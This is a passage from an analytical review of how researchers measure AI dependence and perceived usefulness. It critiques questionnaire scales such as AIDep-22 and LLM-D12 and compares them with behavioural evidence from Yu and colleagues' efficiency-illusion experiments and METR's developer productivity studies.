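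AI dependence is a lasting pattern, so a scale's stability over time is more relevant to measuring it than internal consistency is. Coşkun Aslan and colleagues gave the scale to 55 people twice, a week apart, and the two scores correlated at 0.70. But a week is a short time to test for a lasting pattern, and people who were consistently enthusiastic about AI would also have stable scores, even if they weren't dependent on it.

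### Scales modelled on addiction and on task use

Researchers have built dependence scales from two main sources. Some adapted the symptoms of addiction, such as preoccupation, withdrawal, loss of control and conflict with the rest of life. Others started from the work that people hand to AI.

| Scale | Main model | Items and factors | What the items cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | Addiction | 11 items, usually one overall score | Preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance, loss of control, conflict, change of mood |
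| Generative AI Dependency Scale | Addiction | 11 items: preoccupation, negative consequences, withdrawal | For example, becoming irritable when unable to use generative AI |
| LLM-D12 | Task use and companionship | 12 items: instrumental and relational dependence | For example, turning to the LLM first for decisions, or treating it as a companion |
| AIDep-22 | Both | 22 items: emotional, functional, cognitive, loss of control | For example, failing to cut down, or asking AI before thinking |
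| Academic AI Overreliance Scale | Task use and self-regulated learning | 22 items: cognitive and emotional-dysregulated reliance | Handing over academic reasoning, and discomfort or difficulty studying without AI |

The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale takes its structure from the addiction criteria in the DSM-5, the diagnostic manual of American psychiatry. One item is about becoming "fully absorbed" when using the chatbot. Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency*, accept that such scales are good at detecting harmful overuse, but object that somebody who uses an LLM intensively to work faster can get the same severity score as somebody who uses it to cope with loneliness.

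The LLM-D12 therefore scores instrumental dependence, which concerns tasks and decisions, separately from relational dependence, which concerns company and emotional support. In the Turkish data, the items formed these two groups, with few strong links between them. Separate scores help with the lonely user but don't solve the problem for the efficient one, because the instrumental subscale still has to distinguish needing an LLM from finding it helpful.

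AIDep-22 combines the two approaches. Its emotional and loss-of-control items come from research on phone addiction, its functional items from research on why people adopt technology, and its cognitive items from research on offloading. A score reported as "AI dependence" may therefore measure irritability in one paper and delegation in another.

### Usefulness, workload and offloading

The most direct questionnaires on perceived help measure perceived usefulness, the judgement that a technology makes work faster, easier or better. The concept comes from the Technology Acceptance Model, a theory of why people take up new tools. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Association between perceived usefulness of generative AI for learning and generative AI*, used six items, including one on saving time when searching for information. Zhang (2026), in *The relationship between academic self-efficacy and GenAI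 dependence among college students*, used five, including one on completing learning tasks more efficiently. Because such items are about the tool in general, students have to average over months of good and bad sessions to answer them, and may draw on the tool's reputation as well as on experience.

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) measures the workload of a single task. Hart and Staveland developed it at NASA in the 1980s for work such as flying an aircraft. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, then their own performance, effort and frustration. In the original version, they also compare these six aspects in pairs and choose which contributed more to the workload, and their choices determine how much each rating counts. Many researchers skip the comparisons and average the six ratings equally.

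None of the six questions in NASA-TLX mentions help. If a translator rates the workload of a text at 45 out of 100 after using AI, that score alone doesn't show how much effort the AI saved. If the same translator rates an equally difficult text at 70 without AI, the 25-point difference is an estimate of the reduction in workload. But the translator hasn't said that the AI caused the reduction, and workload can also fall because someone stops checking the output. NASA-TLX is good at detecting changes in felt effort, but researchers have to ask people separately whether they credit the AI with those changes.

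Most of the 20 items in the AI Cognitive Offloading Scale are about what students hand over to AI rather than how much effort they save. Chang (2026), in *Development and validation of the AI cognitive offloading scale*, divides the items into memory offloading, assistive offloading (having AI do or organise parts of a task) and thinking offloading (leaving judgements and decisions to it). A student who often hands tedious tasks to AI would agree with the item about doing so, even if checking the results took hours.

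Other items on the scale are opinions: that delegating complex academic tasks is a smart strategy and not laziness, that learning with AI is true efficiency, and that AI's suggestions are generally scientific and trustworthy. Chang puts the first two under assistive offloading and the third under thinking offloading, although a student could agree with all three and never offload anything.

In Chang's sample of 1,123 students, offloading scores correlated at 0.62 with scores on a separate AI dependence questionnaire. This correlation is high, but the dependence questionnaire also covers functional and cognitive-behavioural reliance, so both questionnaires ask about delegating work. The correlation therefore reflects a good deal of shared content, and gives little reason to think that saving effort leads to distress or loss of control.

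### What the items ask about

A scale's name is a poor guide to its content, so the table sorts the individual items of AIDep-22 and the original LLM-D12 by what a person would have to report to agree with each one.

| Content | AIDep-22 | LLM-D12 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 6 | 5 | Asking AI for answers before thinking |
| Benefit | 2 | 3 | Feeling more rewarded when completing tasks with an LLM |
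| Behaviour and benefit together | 2 | 1 | Delegating tasks because AI does them faster and better |
| Distress without AI | 4 | 1 | Feeling uneasy or insecure without AI's help |
| Loss of control | 5 | 1 | Failing to cut down for long |
| Lost ability or confidence | 3 | 1 | No longer managing complex tasks without AI |

Some items could go in more than one row, but placing them differently would not change the main result. Benefit appears in 4 of the 22 items in AIDep-22 and 4 of the 12 items in the LLM-D12.

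The clearest example is item 7 of AIDep-22, a functional dependence item. It begins "I delegate almost all my academic tasks to AI" and adds a reason, "because it performs them faster and better than I do". To agree, a student has to delegate nearly everything, believe that AI does the work faster and better, and delegate for that reason. Survey researchers call this kind of question double-barrelled, because it covers more than one thing but allows only one answer.

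A student who is behind on every course may let AI write all the essays, knowing that they are worse than the student's own. This student may disagree with item 7 because the reason it gives is wrong. Another student thinks that AI writes better and faster but writes every essay alone in order to learn, and disagrees because the first half of the item is wrong. Both get the same low rating, although only the first delegates the work. Among students who delegate everything, those who think well of AI will score higher, so the item itself helps create a correlation between functional dependence and perceived usefulness.

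Wu and colleagues deliberately turned a question about usefulness into one about dependence, on the theory that students who find AI useful may come to feel inadequate without it. That theory may be right, but the item can't test it because the theory is built into its wording. Researchers could use two separate items, one on how much the student delegates and one on whether AI does the work better, to find out how often the two go together.

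Factor analysis doesn't detect the problem. Item 7 has a loading of 0.78 on functional dependence, among the highest on that factor. In the Turkish LLM-D12, the item about feeling "more rewarded and pleased" when using the LLM averaged 2.99 out of 6, the highest of the six instrumental items. The item on feeling less confident without it averaged 1.87. People more readily reported a benefit than a loss, but both raise the same dependence score. Removing the benefit item would have slightly lowered the subscale's alpha, which by that standard justifies keeping it.

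The items on relational dependence are even more about benefit. Three of them are about feeling less alone or having a richer social life thanks to the LLM. In the Turkish data, the item with the highest loading (0.93) is about feeling less alone when in need of someone to talk to. Measuring comfort raises the same difficulty as measuring cognitive assistance, because a person who gets comfort from a chatbot but could easily do without it will score as more dependent than a person who gets none.

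On AIDep-22, agreeing only with the items that mention a benefit would not make a student look dependent. Wu and colleagues treat an average below 2.50 as low dependence, and a student who strongly agreed with those four items and strongly disagreed with the other 18 would average 1.73. If the same student also strongly agreed with the six behaviour items, the average would be 2.82, which counts as moderate dependence, even though the student reported no distress, loss of control or lost ability. A student with the opposite answers, who reported all three of those problems but no benefit or heavy use, would average 3.18 and fall into the same band. The four subscale scores distinguish these students better, though the functional dependence subscale still mixes behaviour, benefit and lost ability.

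The behaviour items are also limited, because they record what people say they do. A later survey, *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2026), calls dependence a behavioural outcome but measures it by questionnaire. Items on lost ability are harder still to answer, because people must compare what they can do now with what they could do before, and they may not judge this well. In three studies pooled in *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), self-rated knowledge of AI had a correlation of only 0.055 with test results.

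### How strongly usefulness and dependence correlate

Two surveys of Chinese students measured both perceived usefulness and dependence. Liu and Liu found a correlation of 0.31 between the two among 1,869 students in Changde. Zhang found 0.40 among 428 students at five universities in eastern China. Usefulness scores accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in dependence in the first survey and 16 per cent in the second.

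Correlations of this size are too low for the two questionnaires to be measuring the same thing. Zhang's scales passed the Fornell-Larcker check, and in Liu and Liu's data a model with a separate factor for each of the four questionnaires fitted far better than a single-factor model. These results are the best evidence that a dependence scale can be distinct from perceived help, but they apply only to the scales in those two surveys, not to AIDep-22 or the LLM-D12. Liu and Liu used the Generative AI Dependency Scale, whose factors are about preoccupation, harm and withdrawal, and Zhang's example of a dependence item is about anxiety when AI is unavailable.

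Because those items are mostly about problems, shared wording is unlikely to explain the correlations. Students who find AI useful may come to depend on it, or students who already depend on it may come to see it as useful, perhaps to justify the habit. Deadline pressure could increase both dependence and perceived usefulness by making quick help more valuable and its absence more upsetting. The distress items may also indirectly measure usefulness, since losing a tool that saves hours of work the night before a deadline would upset almost anyone.

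A habit of agreeing with questionnaire items could also contribute. In Liu and Liu's survey, women scored slightly higher than men on all four questionnaires, including self-regulation and procrastination, even though these two correlated negatively across the whole sample. This pattern would appear if women agreed more readily with items in general, but real differences between women and men could also produce it. Both papers report statistical checks for bias from relying on questionnaires alone, and Liu and Liu acknowledge that such checks cannot rule out this bias.

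Both papers also fit the correlations into longer causal chains. In Liu and Liu's, students who find AI useful regulate their own learning less, procrastinate more and so become more dependent. But they collected all their data at one time and state that the analysis cannot establish this order. Zhang describes giving two questionnaires three weeks apart, and writes that stress increased perceived usefulness, which strengthened dependence. But the students rated both usefulness and dependence in the second questionnaire, so the delay provides no evidence about which came first. To find that out, researchers would have to measure both repeatedly, or change how useful the AI is and see whether dependence changes too.

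### People who call themselves dependent

Milton and colleagues instead asked people directly whether they felt dependent. Through a newsletter for interns and an online research platform, they recruited 290 young Americans who all used chatbots at least weekly. In mid-2025 the participants described in their own words what AI dependence meant to them, said whether they felt dependent, and then rated items from existing scales. Seventy-four agreed, somewhat or strongly, that they were dependent on AI chatbots.

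On average, these 74 respondents disagreed with the items on the dependence scales. Their median rating was 2 out of 4 both for relying too much on chatbots and for feeling uneasy, anxious or upset without them. It was 1 out of 5, the lowest possible, for being emotionally dependent and for being unable to bear losing access. The main exception was the item on becoming fully absorbed, which had a median of 3 out of 4.

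The 74 rated these items higher overall than the other participants did. Across the whole sample, self-described dependence correlated at between 0.39 and 0.50 with the dependence items that passed the researchers' statistical tests. It also correlated at 0.50 with interest in using chatbots in daily life, as strongly as with the best items about needing chatbots or suffering without them, and at 0.45 with wanting to use them at work. The strongest correlation in the published tables, 0.53, was with how often people used chatbots. Milton and colleagues list correlations only for items that passed their tests, so the remaining dependence items probably correlated no more strongly.

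Milton and colleagues conclude that existing scales do not match young people's experience of dependence. Another possible explanation is that many of the 74 meant "I use it a lot and like it" when they called themselves dependent, in which case their low scores on the scales were accurate. The single question about feeling dependent is no more objective than the scales, and participants answered it just after writing their own definitions of dependence, which often included efficiency.

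Their written answers suggest that both explanations are partly right. Some described little more than a convenient way to plan or check facts, but others described a loss of ability or confidence. One wrote, "I almost feel helpless sometimes without an AI chatbot", despite knowing they could learn without one. A programmer reported that their coding skills had begun to weaken as they spent more time reviewing code and less time writing it. Another participant wondered whether their skills were as good as they had believed. These accounts are mostly closer to the questionnaire items on lost ability and confidence than to craving. AIDep-22 has three such items and the LLM-D12 has one.

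Milton and colleagues recommend that future scales cover chronic use, efficiency, delegation, declining abilities, loss of confidence and effects on social life. Most of these would fill gaps, but including efficiency would repeat the mistake in item 7. If saved time counts as a symptom of dependence, every satisfied user will score as slightly dependent.

In Milton and colleagues' survey, people who called themselves dependent used chatbots more often than the others, but the length of their sessions did not differ significantly. Similarly, scores on Wu and colleagues' AIDep-22 correlated more strongly with how often students used AI (0.37) than with how long they used it (0.12), and most strongly with the variety of tasks they used it for (0.48). Some American states require companion chatbots to warn users after three hours. Milton and colleagues suggest that future policy might also consider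 frequency, but they do not regard their survey as sufficient grounds for changing the law.

### Whether dependence is an addiction

The low ratings in that survey are relevant to a dispute about scales modelled on addiction. Critics such as Milton and colleagues warn that applying the symptoms of drug addiction to chatbot use risks treating ordinary use as an illness. Oleas and colleagues point out that models of technology addiction grew out of social media and video games, which hold people's attention with pleasure and unpredictable rewards. A student who has AI summarise a textbook is mainly trying to get work done. Frequent use may be a sensible way to learn, so they interpret high scores on their own scale as possible delegation of thinking, not as a disorder.

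Wu and colleagues give good reasons for including distress and loss of control in a scale. They agree that heavy use is not dependence, since a student may use AI intensively for one project and then stop. They see the difference as whether the student can stop, so they measure loss of control separately. They also argue that students who seek reassurance from AI need different support from students who cannot limit their use, and a scale without items on distress and loss of control could not distinguish the two groups.

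The two sides ask more similar questions than their arguments suggest. Oleas and colleagues reject the addiction model, but one factor in their scale covers discomfort and difficulty when AI is unavailable, which is close to withdrawal in an addiction scale. They maintain that their concept is distinct from addiction-like dependence, but they could not test this because their surveys included no other scale. Much of the disagreement is about what a high score means. Critics of the addiction model have the stronger case here, because Wu and colleagues describe AIDep-22 as a diagnostic tool without having compared its scores with any clinical assessment. Liu and Liu are more careful and use their dependence scores only to compare how strong the tendency is.

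Items on distress and loss of control are the most useful ones available for separating dependence from perceived help. A satisfied user can truthfully deny having tried and failed to cut down, but would have to agree with many of the items on delegation and benefit. However, items on distress and loss of control can miss people who have lost the ability to work alone but have not noticed, which may happen when a chatbot is always available and they never have to manage without it.

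## Studies that compare what users report with what they do

Questionnaires on dependence and usefulness rely on self-reports. Researchers can check these reports by timing people, marking their answers to tasks or recording when they use AI. Such checks can reveal two separate mistakes. People may misreport how much they rely on AI, and they may misjudge how much it helps them even when they report their reliance accurately. For example, an accountant may know exactly how many emails she gives a chatbot each day but wrongly believe that it saves her an hour.

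### How well people report their own reliance

The most direct way to compare reports with behaviour is to ask people how much they over-rely on AI and then measure their over-reliance. In a 2025 study of programming students, self-assessed and measured over-reliance correlated at 0.355, so the self-assessments accounted for about 13 per cent of the variation in behaviour. If both measures are normally distributed, a student whose self-assessment is above the median has a 62 per cent chance of measured over-reliance above the median, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. A correlation of this size can reveal a tendency in a large group, but a teacher who used self-assessments to identify students who need help would often choose the wrong ones.

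Random error in either measure lowers the correlation between them, so poor self-knowledge doesn't explain all of the mismatch. Statisticians estimate what the correlation would be without this error by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. A measure's reliability is the share of its variation that isn't random. If both reliabilities were 0.7, the corrected correlation would be 0.355 / 0.7, or 0.51, and self-assessment would still account for only about a quarter of the variation in over-reliance.

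In a small engineering education study, students made 2 revisions in 45 opportunities, or about 4 per cent. At most two students could differ from the rest, so no self-report could track this behaviour closely. Even if all 45 opportunities were independent, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 15 per cent. Judging whether a low rate is good or bad also requires knowing how many of the answers needed revising.

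In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison, with 2,691 people in three preregistered studies. They wrote 12 easy tasks and a harder version of each. The easy ones included adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medallist and finding the spelling mistake in a sentence. The harder ones included adding seven numbers and naming five medallists, but people could do any of them unaided in under five minutes. One group read the tasks and said whether they would rather do each one alone or with an AI model. Another 498 people did four tasks each, with a chatbot (GPT-4o) directly below the answer box.

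| | Chose AI when asked | Used AI when doing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 20% | 38% |
| Harder tasks | 46% | 57% |
| All tasks | 33% | 47% |

The gap was widest on some of the most trivial tasks. On five of them, an average of 2.3 per cent of people chose AI when asked, but between 21 and 54 per cent of those who did the tasks used it. For example, more than a fifth asked the chatbot what day comes two days after Monday.

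Yu and colleagues conclude that people do not realise how much they use AI. Their data do not quite show that, because the choices and the behaviour came from different people, so no one's answer was compared with their own behaviour. The researchers separated the groups because people who have just stated a preference may stick to it to be consistent. The question also asked for a preference, while a single prompt counted as use. Someone who prefers to do a sum alone, but then checks the result with the chatbot, would therefore count as a user without having misreported their preference. Convenience probably mattered too. When Yu and colleagues asked participants in a later study why they had used AI, one replied, "I used AI because it was there."

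The result is still a reason for caution with questionnaires that ask people how they would use AI, because their stated preferences may greatly understate what they do when a chatbot is in front of them. It applies less to questionnaires about past use, because those depend on memory.

In the same study, people who scored higher on a short scale of positive attitudes to AI used the chatbot on more tasks, whereas enjoyment of thinking did not predict use. Enthusiasm for AI can therefore raise actual reliance, not just questionnaire scores.

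### Predicted and actual savings on simple tasks

In their second study, Yu and colleagues compared the time and effort people expected AI to save with the actual savings. A sample of 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take and how much effort they would need, alone and with AI. The researchers randomly assigned a second sample of 1,001 people to work alone or with AI, timed them with a hidden clock, and asked them to rate the workload from 1 to 7 on each of five items adapted from NASA-TLX. The two samples had 307 people in common.

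| | Alone | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual time | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Predicted effort | 2.66 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Effort reported after the task | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62 |

People saved about an eighth as much time with AI as they had predicted, a saving small enough to be due to chance. They saved about two thirds as much effort as they had predicted, and that saving was clearly real. They knew roughly how long they would take alone, but expected the work with AI to take half as long as it actually did. They also knew how easy the task would feel with AI, but overestimated how hard it would feel without it.

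These expectations were specific to AI. When the helper was another participant, whom the researchers described as highly intelligent, people expected to save only about 11 seconds.

People working with AI spent most of their time writing prompts and handling the replies. Writing prompts took 48.7 seconds on average, even though 41 per cent of them were pasted from the instructions, and reading and using the reply took another 37.6 seconds. A faster model would therefore have made little difference. AI made people 10 seconds slower on the easy tasks. Given the overall average, it must have saved them more than 20 seconds on the harder ones, and it saved 89 seconds on writing a five-sentence product review.

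Three features of the design affect what these numbers mean. Everyone in the AI group had to use the chatbot, even on tasks where it wasn't worth using, so the average understates what selective users could gain. Yu and colleagues also excluded incorrect and careless answers before comparing times. These made up 4.7 per cent of the answers from people working alone and 2.3 per cent from people with AI, so the comparison leaves out a small benefit in quality. Finally, every task was short, and the time it takes to write a prompt matters much more when the task is adding two numbers than when it is drafting a contract.

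The time saving is also a different kind of evidence from the effort saving, because it is a measured benefit, whereas the effort ratings show only how the work felt. Nobody asked the participants afterwards how much time they thought AI had saved them, so the time illusion in this study is an error of expectation, which might disappear once people have done the task.

A companion paper by the same team, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), describes almost the same experiment with 1,237 people. They expected AI to save 68.5 seconds, but again the overall times with and without it did not differ measurably. The sample sizes and some of the tasks differ between the papers, so the two datasets are not identical. The team does not state whether they overlap, so the safest approach is to treat both papers as one body of evidence.

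One of its tasks shows how the illusion can arise. People had to construct an argument with the same logical form as an example about rain and rainbows. They expected AI to save them more than two minutes, but they took nearly two minutes longer with it, because GPT-4o replied in formal logic notation and they had to work out what it meant. When people predict how much time AI will save, they may overlook the time it takes to read and understand the answer.

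Yu and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people mistake an easier task for a shorter one. Completion time and reported effort correlated at only 0.26, so a task can take a long time and still feel easy. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it, because people predicted times without doing the tasks. Any confusion of ease with speed would have to come from their earlier experience with AI.

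### Effort when people choose AI and when they are assigned it

AI users reported less effort only when the researchers decided who would use AI. In the first study by Yu and colleagues, where people chose whether to use a chatbot, those who used it reported slightly more effort than those who worked alone (2.11 against 1.99). In the third study, which also offered a choice, AI users again reported more effort and took about 7 seconds longer.

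When people choose whether to use AI, this reversal can appear even if AI makes the work easier for everyone who uses it. Suppose half of a group would rate the effort of doing a sum at 3 and the other half at 1.5, and using AI lowers either rating by 0.6. If only the people who find the sum hard use AI, they will report 2.4 and the others 1.5. AI will then appear to add 0.9 points of effort, although it lowered every user's rating by 0.6. In the third study, people who found the tasks difficult were more likely to use AI.

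Random assignment removes this problem, so the result from the randomly assigned groups deserves more weight. It also weakens Yu and colleagues' conclusion that people often use AI when it saves neither time nor effort. On easy tasks, people assigned to AI took 10 seconds longer but found the work less demanding. Using AI to save effort on these tasks may be lazy, but it isn't obviously a mistake when the delay is only a few seconds.

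It is also not over-reliance in the usual sense if the chatbot's answer is right. Yu and colleagues describe a risk of over-reliance because they are concerned with benefit, specifically with people who use AI without gaining from it.

### How using AI once affects the next choice

Overestimating AI's benefits would matter less if people learned from experience. The third study by Yu and colleagues tested whether they do, with 592 participants. The researchers assigned some to do two tasks with AI, some to do two tasks alone, and a control group to fill in a personality questionnaire instead. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI.

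Participants who had started with AI chose it for 44.5 per cent of the later tasks, compared with 27.7 per cent for those who had started alone. Starting with AI raised later use above the control group's level, but starting alone did not reduce it below that level. The increase appeared whether the first two tasks were easy or hard.

Earlier correlations between using AI's help and rating it highly could not establish causation. Because this experiment randomly assigned who started with AI, it shows that making people use AI caused them to choose it more often, even on tasks where the second study indicates that it slowed them down.

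What carried over is less certain. Yu and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which using AI distorts people's beliefs about how much time it saves, and those beliefs encourage more use. People who had started with AI agreed less strongly that the easy tasks were faster to do alone, but the difference was about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, and participants generally still agreed. They also answered this question at the end, after choosing whether to use AI on the last two tasks. Their weaker agreement may have caused their choices, or they may have adjusted their view to fit what they had just done.

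Inertia could also explain the result, as the researchers acknowledge. One participant continued with the chatbot because they were "already using" it. Participants told to use AI at the start may also have thought the experimenters expected them to keep using it. Asking people about their beliefs before they choose would help separate these explanations, as would a break of several days between the first tasks and the later ones. Because the study had no such break, it shows only a carry-over lasting minutes, whereas AI dependence is defined as a lasting pattern.

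Beliefs about time were nevertheless closely tied to behaviour. The more strongly participants believed that working alone was faster, the less likely they were to have used AI. Both those who used AI and those who did not commonly gave speed as the reason for their choice. Expecting AI to help therefore seems to be one cause of reliance on it.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

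People should be better able to judge an AI after weeks of real work than after imagining a sum. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this with 16 experienced programmers in early 2025. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), the programmers listed 246 tasks from open-source software projects, and the researchers randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which newer systems have since far surpassed.

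The developers forecast beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, but it increased their time by 19 per cent. Afterwards they still believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster. This last figure measures perceived help directly because, unlike the predictions about short tasks, it is a judgement of help already received. After the developers had used AI, their estimate was only about 4 points closer to the measured result, although it had been wrong by about 40.

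Outsiders' predictions were further off, with economists expecting a saving of 39 per cent and machine learning experts 38 per cent. The developers' belief may therefore have come as much from a general expectation about AI as from anything they felt while coding.

The slowdown is less certain than the headline figure suggests. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, re-analysed the public data and found that AI increased the time for a typical task by 19 per cent and the total hours by 24 per cent. A method suited to a sample of only 16 developers gives a range of plausible values for the 19 per cent figure from a saving of 0.2 per cent to an increase of 41.6 per cent, which just includes no effect. A saving of 20 per cent lies far outside that range, so the developers overestimated how much AI had helped them, whether it slowed them or made no difference.

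Developers did each task only once, either with AI allowed or without it, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Lijo calculates that the data are compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3 to 82 per cent of the tasks. The developers could have been right that AI often saved them time. If it saved a little time on most tasks and lost a lot on a few, developers would still be slower on average, and the many small successes might be easier to remember.

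Lijo also argues that timing a task can miss some of the work involved. In his example, two analysts use AI for a report that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six, but that time doesn't include the work someone else will have to do to find and fix the errors. In METR's data, developers spent 14.9 minutes per task on corrections after code review when they could use AI and 9.7 when they could not, a difference that could be due to chance.

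### Why developers declined to work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported on it in February, with data on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18 per cent less time when they could use AI, with a plausible range from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new developers took 4 per cent less, with a range from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both estimates suggest a speedup, but both ranges include no effect.

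METR considers even these figures unreliable, mainly because a growing number of developers would not take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant never finished any of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once and did other work while they waited, so they could not easily say how long a task had taken. METR believes the missing people and tasks were mostly those for which AI would have saved the most time, and that the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates.

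The refusals are behaviour that might indicate dependence. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, concludes from them that developers have become so reliant on AI that they will not work without it. The developers' comments to METR offer some support for this. One compared working by hand to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber, and said that doing too much of it would make their head explode. This person would probably agree with the items on a dependence questionnaire about discomfort when AI is unavailable.

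METR researcher Kwa (2026) treats the same refusals as a sign that AI's gains had become large. The developers' comments also support this. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. At METR's rate of $50 an hour, doing such a task by hand would earn an extra $900 for 18 more hours of work. Anyone who values their time at more than $50 an hour would do better to decline, even if they could work happily without AI. METR had paid $150 an hour in the first experiment, and it believes the pay cut contributed to the refusals.

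The Uber comparison also fits this reading, since someone who complains about walking across a city still knows how to walk. Developers in the second experiment had a median of ten years' experience, and those who took part completed many tasks without AI. If they had lost skill, their work without AI would be worse than it was before they had AI, but METR did not compare the two.

A third possibility is that the developers sincerely overestimated AI's usefulness. METR attributes the refusals mainly to higher expectations of how much time AI would save, and its first experiment had shown that such expectations could be wrong by 40 percentage points. If the person who expected to save 18 hours would have saved only three, the refusal was a reasonable decision based on a bad estimate rather than a symptom of dependence.

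On balance, the refusals are better evidence of perceived help than of dependence, because both the developers' comments and METR's interviews point to expected savings. They are not good evidence of measured benefit, since METR never recorded times for the people who refused. Offering different rates of pay would help to distinguish perceived help from dependence. A developer who declines at 50 dollars but accepts at 150 is weighing the pay against the expected savings. One who declines at every rate, or accepts and then struggles with work that was once routine, looks more dependent.

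### Self-reported gains in speed and value

With experiments harder to run, METR also surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers between February and April 2026 about how much AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

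The answers about value are lower partly because AI changes which tasks people do. Suppose a researcher spends 38 hours on ordinary work that AI does not speed up, and two hours getting AI to build a dashboard that would have taken 40 hours by hand. Without AI, the same work would have taken 78 hours, so the researcher can truthfully report working almost twice as fast. But if the dashboard is worth no more than two hours of ordinary work, AI has not increased the value of the week's work. An accurate report of a large gain in speed can therefore mislead anyone who reads it as a gain in useful output.

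Three findings also give reason to doubt the reports of value. Two of METR's questions should have produced matching answers but did not. Of the seven people who reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions, METR could inspect public work from two, and it concluded that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. They may have corrected or overcorrected their estimates because they knew about the earlier experiment, or they may have had different work to do. If knowing about a past study can change people's answers, the answers reflect more than their productivity.

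Looking back, the survey's median respondent estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first experiment was finding that AI slowed developers down. This is only a rough comparison because the people and tasks differed, and value is not the same as speed. The survey's threefold gain in speed is also far above the 18 and 4 per cent time savings in METR's second experiment, which correspond to working 1.2 and 1.04 times as fast. The true gain could be well above those estimates because they left out the keenest users and most suitable tasks. The survey may be biased upward, since only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied.

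The median participant said they would give up 29 per cent of a month's salary to keep access to AI for that month. METR regards this as weak evidence, since nobody had to pay and employers receive much of the value of an employee's extra output. The figure also can't be used to tell usefulness from dependence, because either would make people willing to pay.

An individual user may also not see all the drawbacks of AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied work records from 718 firms and found that AI coding tools raised coding productivity, but that the gains did not fully carry through to the firms' software output. After firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. A programmer who reports finishing sooner may be right, even if a colleague's extra time checking the code offsets part of the time saved.

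METR has since tried a design that avoids asking anyone to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, both made by Anthropic, to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The pilot measured the benefit of one model over another, so it cannot show how much either helps compared with no AI, which is what the survey respondents were trying to estimate.

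### When the benefit is real but the judgement is still wrong

In both METR's first experiment and the work of Yu and colleagues, people overestimated how much an AI helped them when it saved them little or no time. People can also misjudge their results when AI does help. In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser*, Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people use an AI to solve 20 logic problems from a law school admission test. They scored about three points higher than a comparison population that had taken the test without AI, but they overestimated their scores by about four points.

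The four-point overestimate is an error about the finished work, not directly about the AI. Many people overestimate their test scores without any help, so it does not measure how much AI inflated the participants' confidence. The participants also did not say how many of their points they owed to the AI. Someone who thinks they scored 17 when they scored 13 might overestimate the AI's contribution, or might underestimate it by taking the credit themselves. To measure the error in perceived help, researchers would have to ask people who used AI what they would have scored alone and compare the answers with the scores of a randomly assigned group that worked without it.

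Perceived savings are therefore a poor substitute for measured benefit, and adjusting them by a fixed amount would not fix this. The error was about 40 percentage points for METR's developers, but it varied with the task in the experiments on simple work, and in the logic exercise it reversed the direction of the effect. In the companion paper by Yu and colleagues, people expected AI to speed up 18 of the 24 tasks, and it measurably did so for three. With about 68 people per task in each group, the study could have missed some small savings. Still, anyone who used the predictions to decide where to use AI would have chosen many tasks on which it made no detectable difference.

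Self-reports of reliance carry some information about behaviour, as the programming students' answers did. Errors about time savings don't show whether those self-reports are too high or too low. A developer who wrongly believes that AI saves two hours a day may still report accurately that they use it for every task.

An inaccurate estimate of time saved can still be a good measure of perceived help. The METR developers who believed that AI had made them 20 per cent faster were wrong about their speed, but they had felt helped. Their answer is an error only as a measurement of time, so a researcher who studies perceived help should leave it uncorrected.

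## Experiments that change the order of human and AI answers

When researchers record a person's answer before showing them the AI's, they can see whether the AI changed it. But people who have just committed to an answer may treat advice differently from people who see the AI's output from the start, as users of most AI tools do. Several teams have varied the order to measure how it affects both reliance and how helpful people find the AI.

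### What each order reveals

| Order | What researchers observe | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The person answers, then sees the AI's output | The first answer, the AI's answer and any change | What the person would have done with the AI there from the start |
| The AI's output appears together with the task | The AI's answer and the final answer | The answer the person would have given alone |
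| The AI's output comes first, and the person then reviews it | What the person accepts, edits or rejects | The answer the person would have given alone, and what they would have looked at without the AI's lead |

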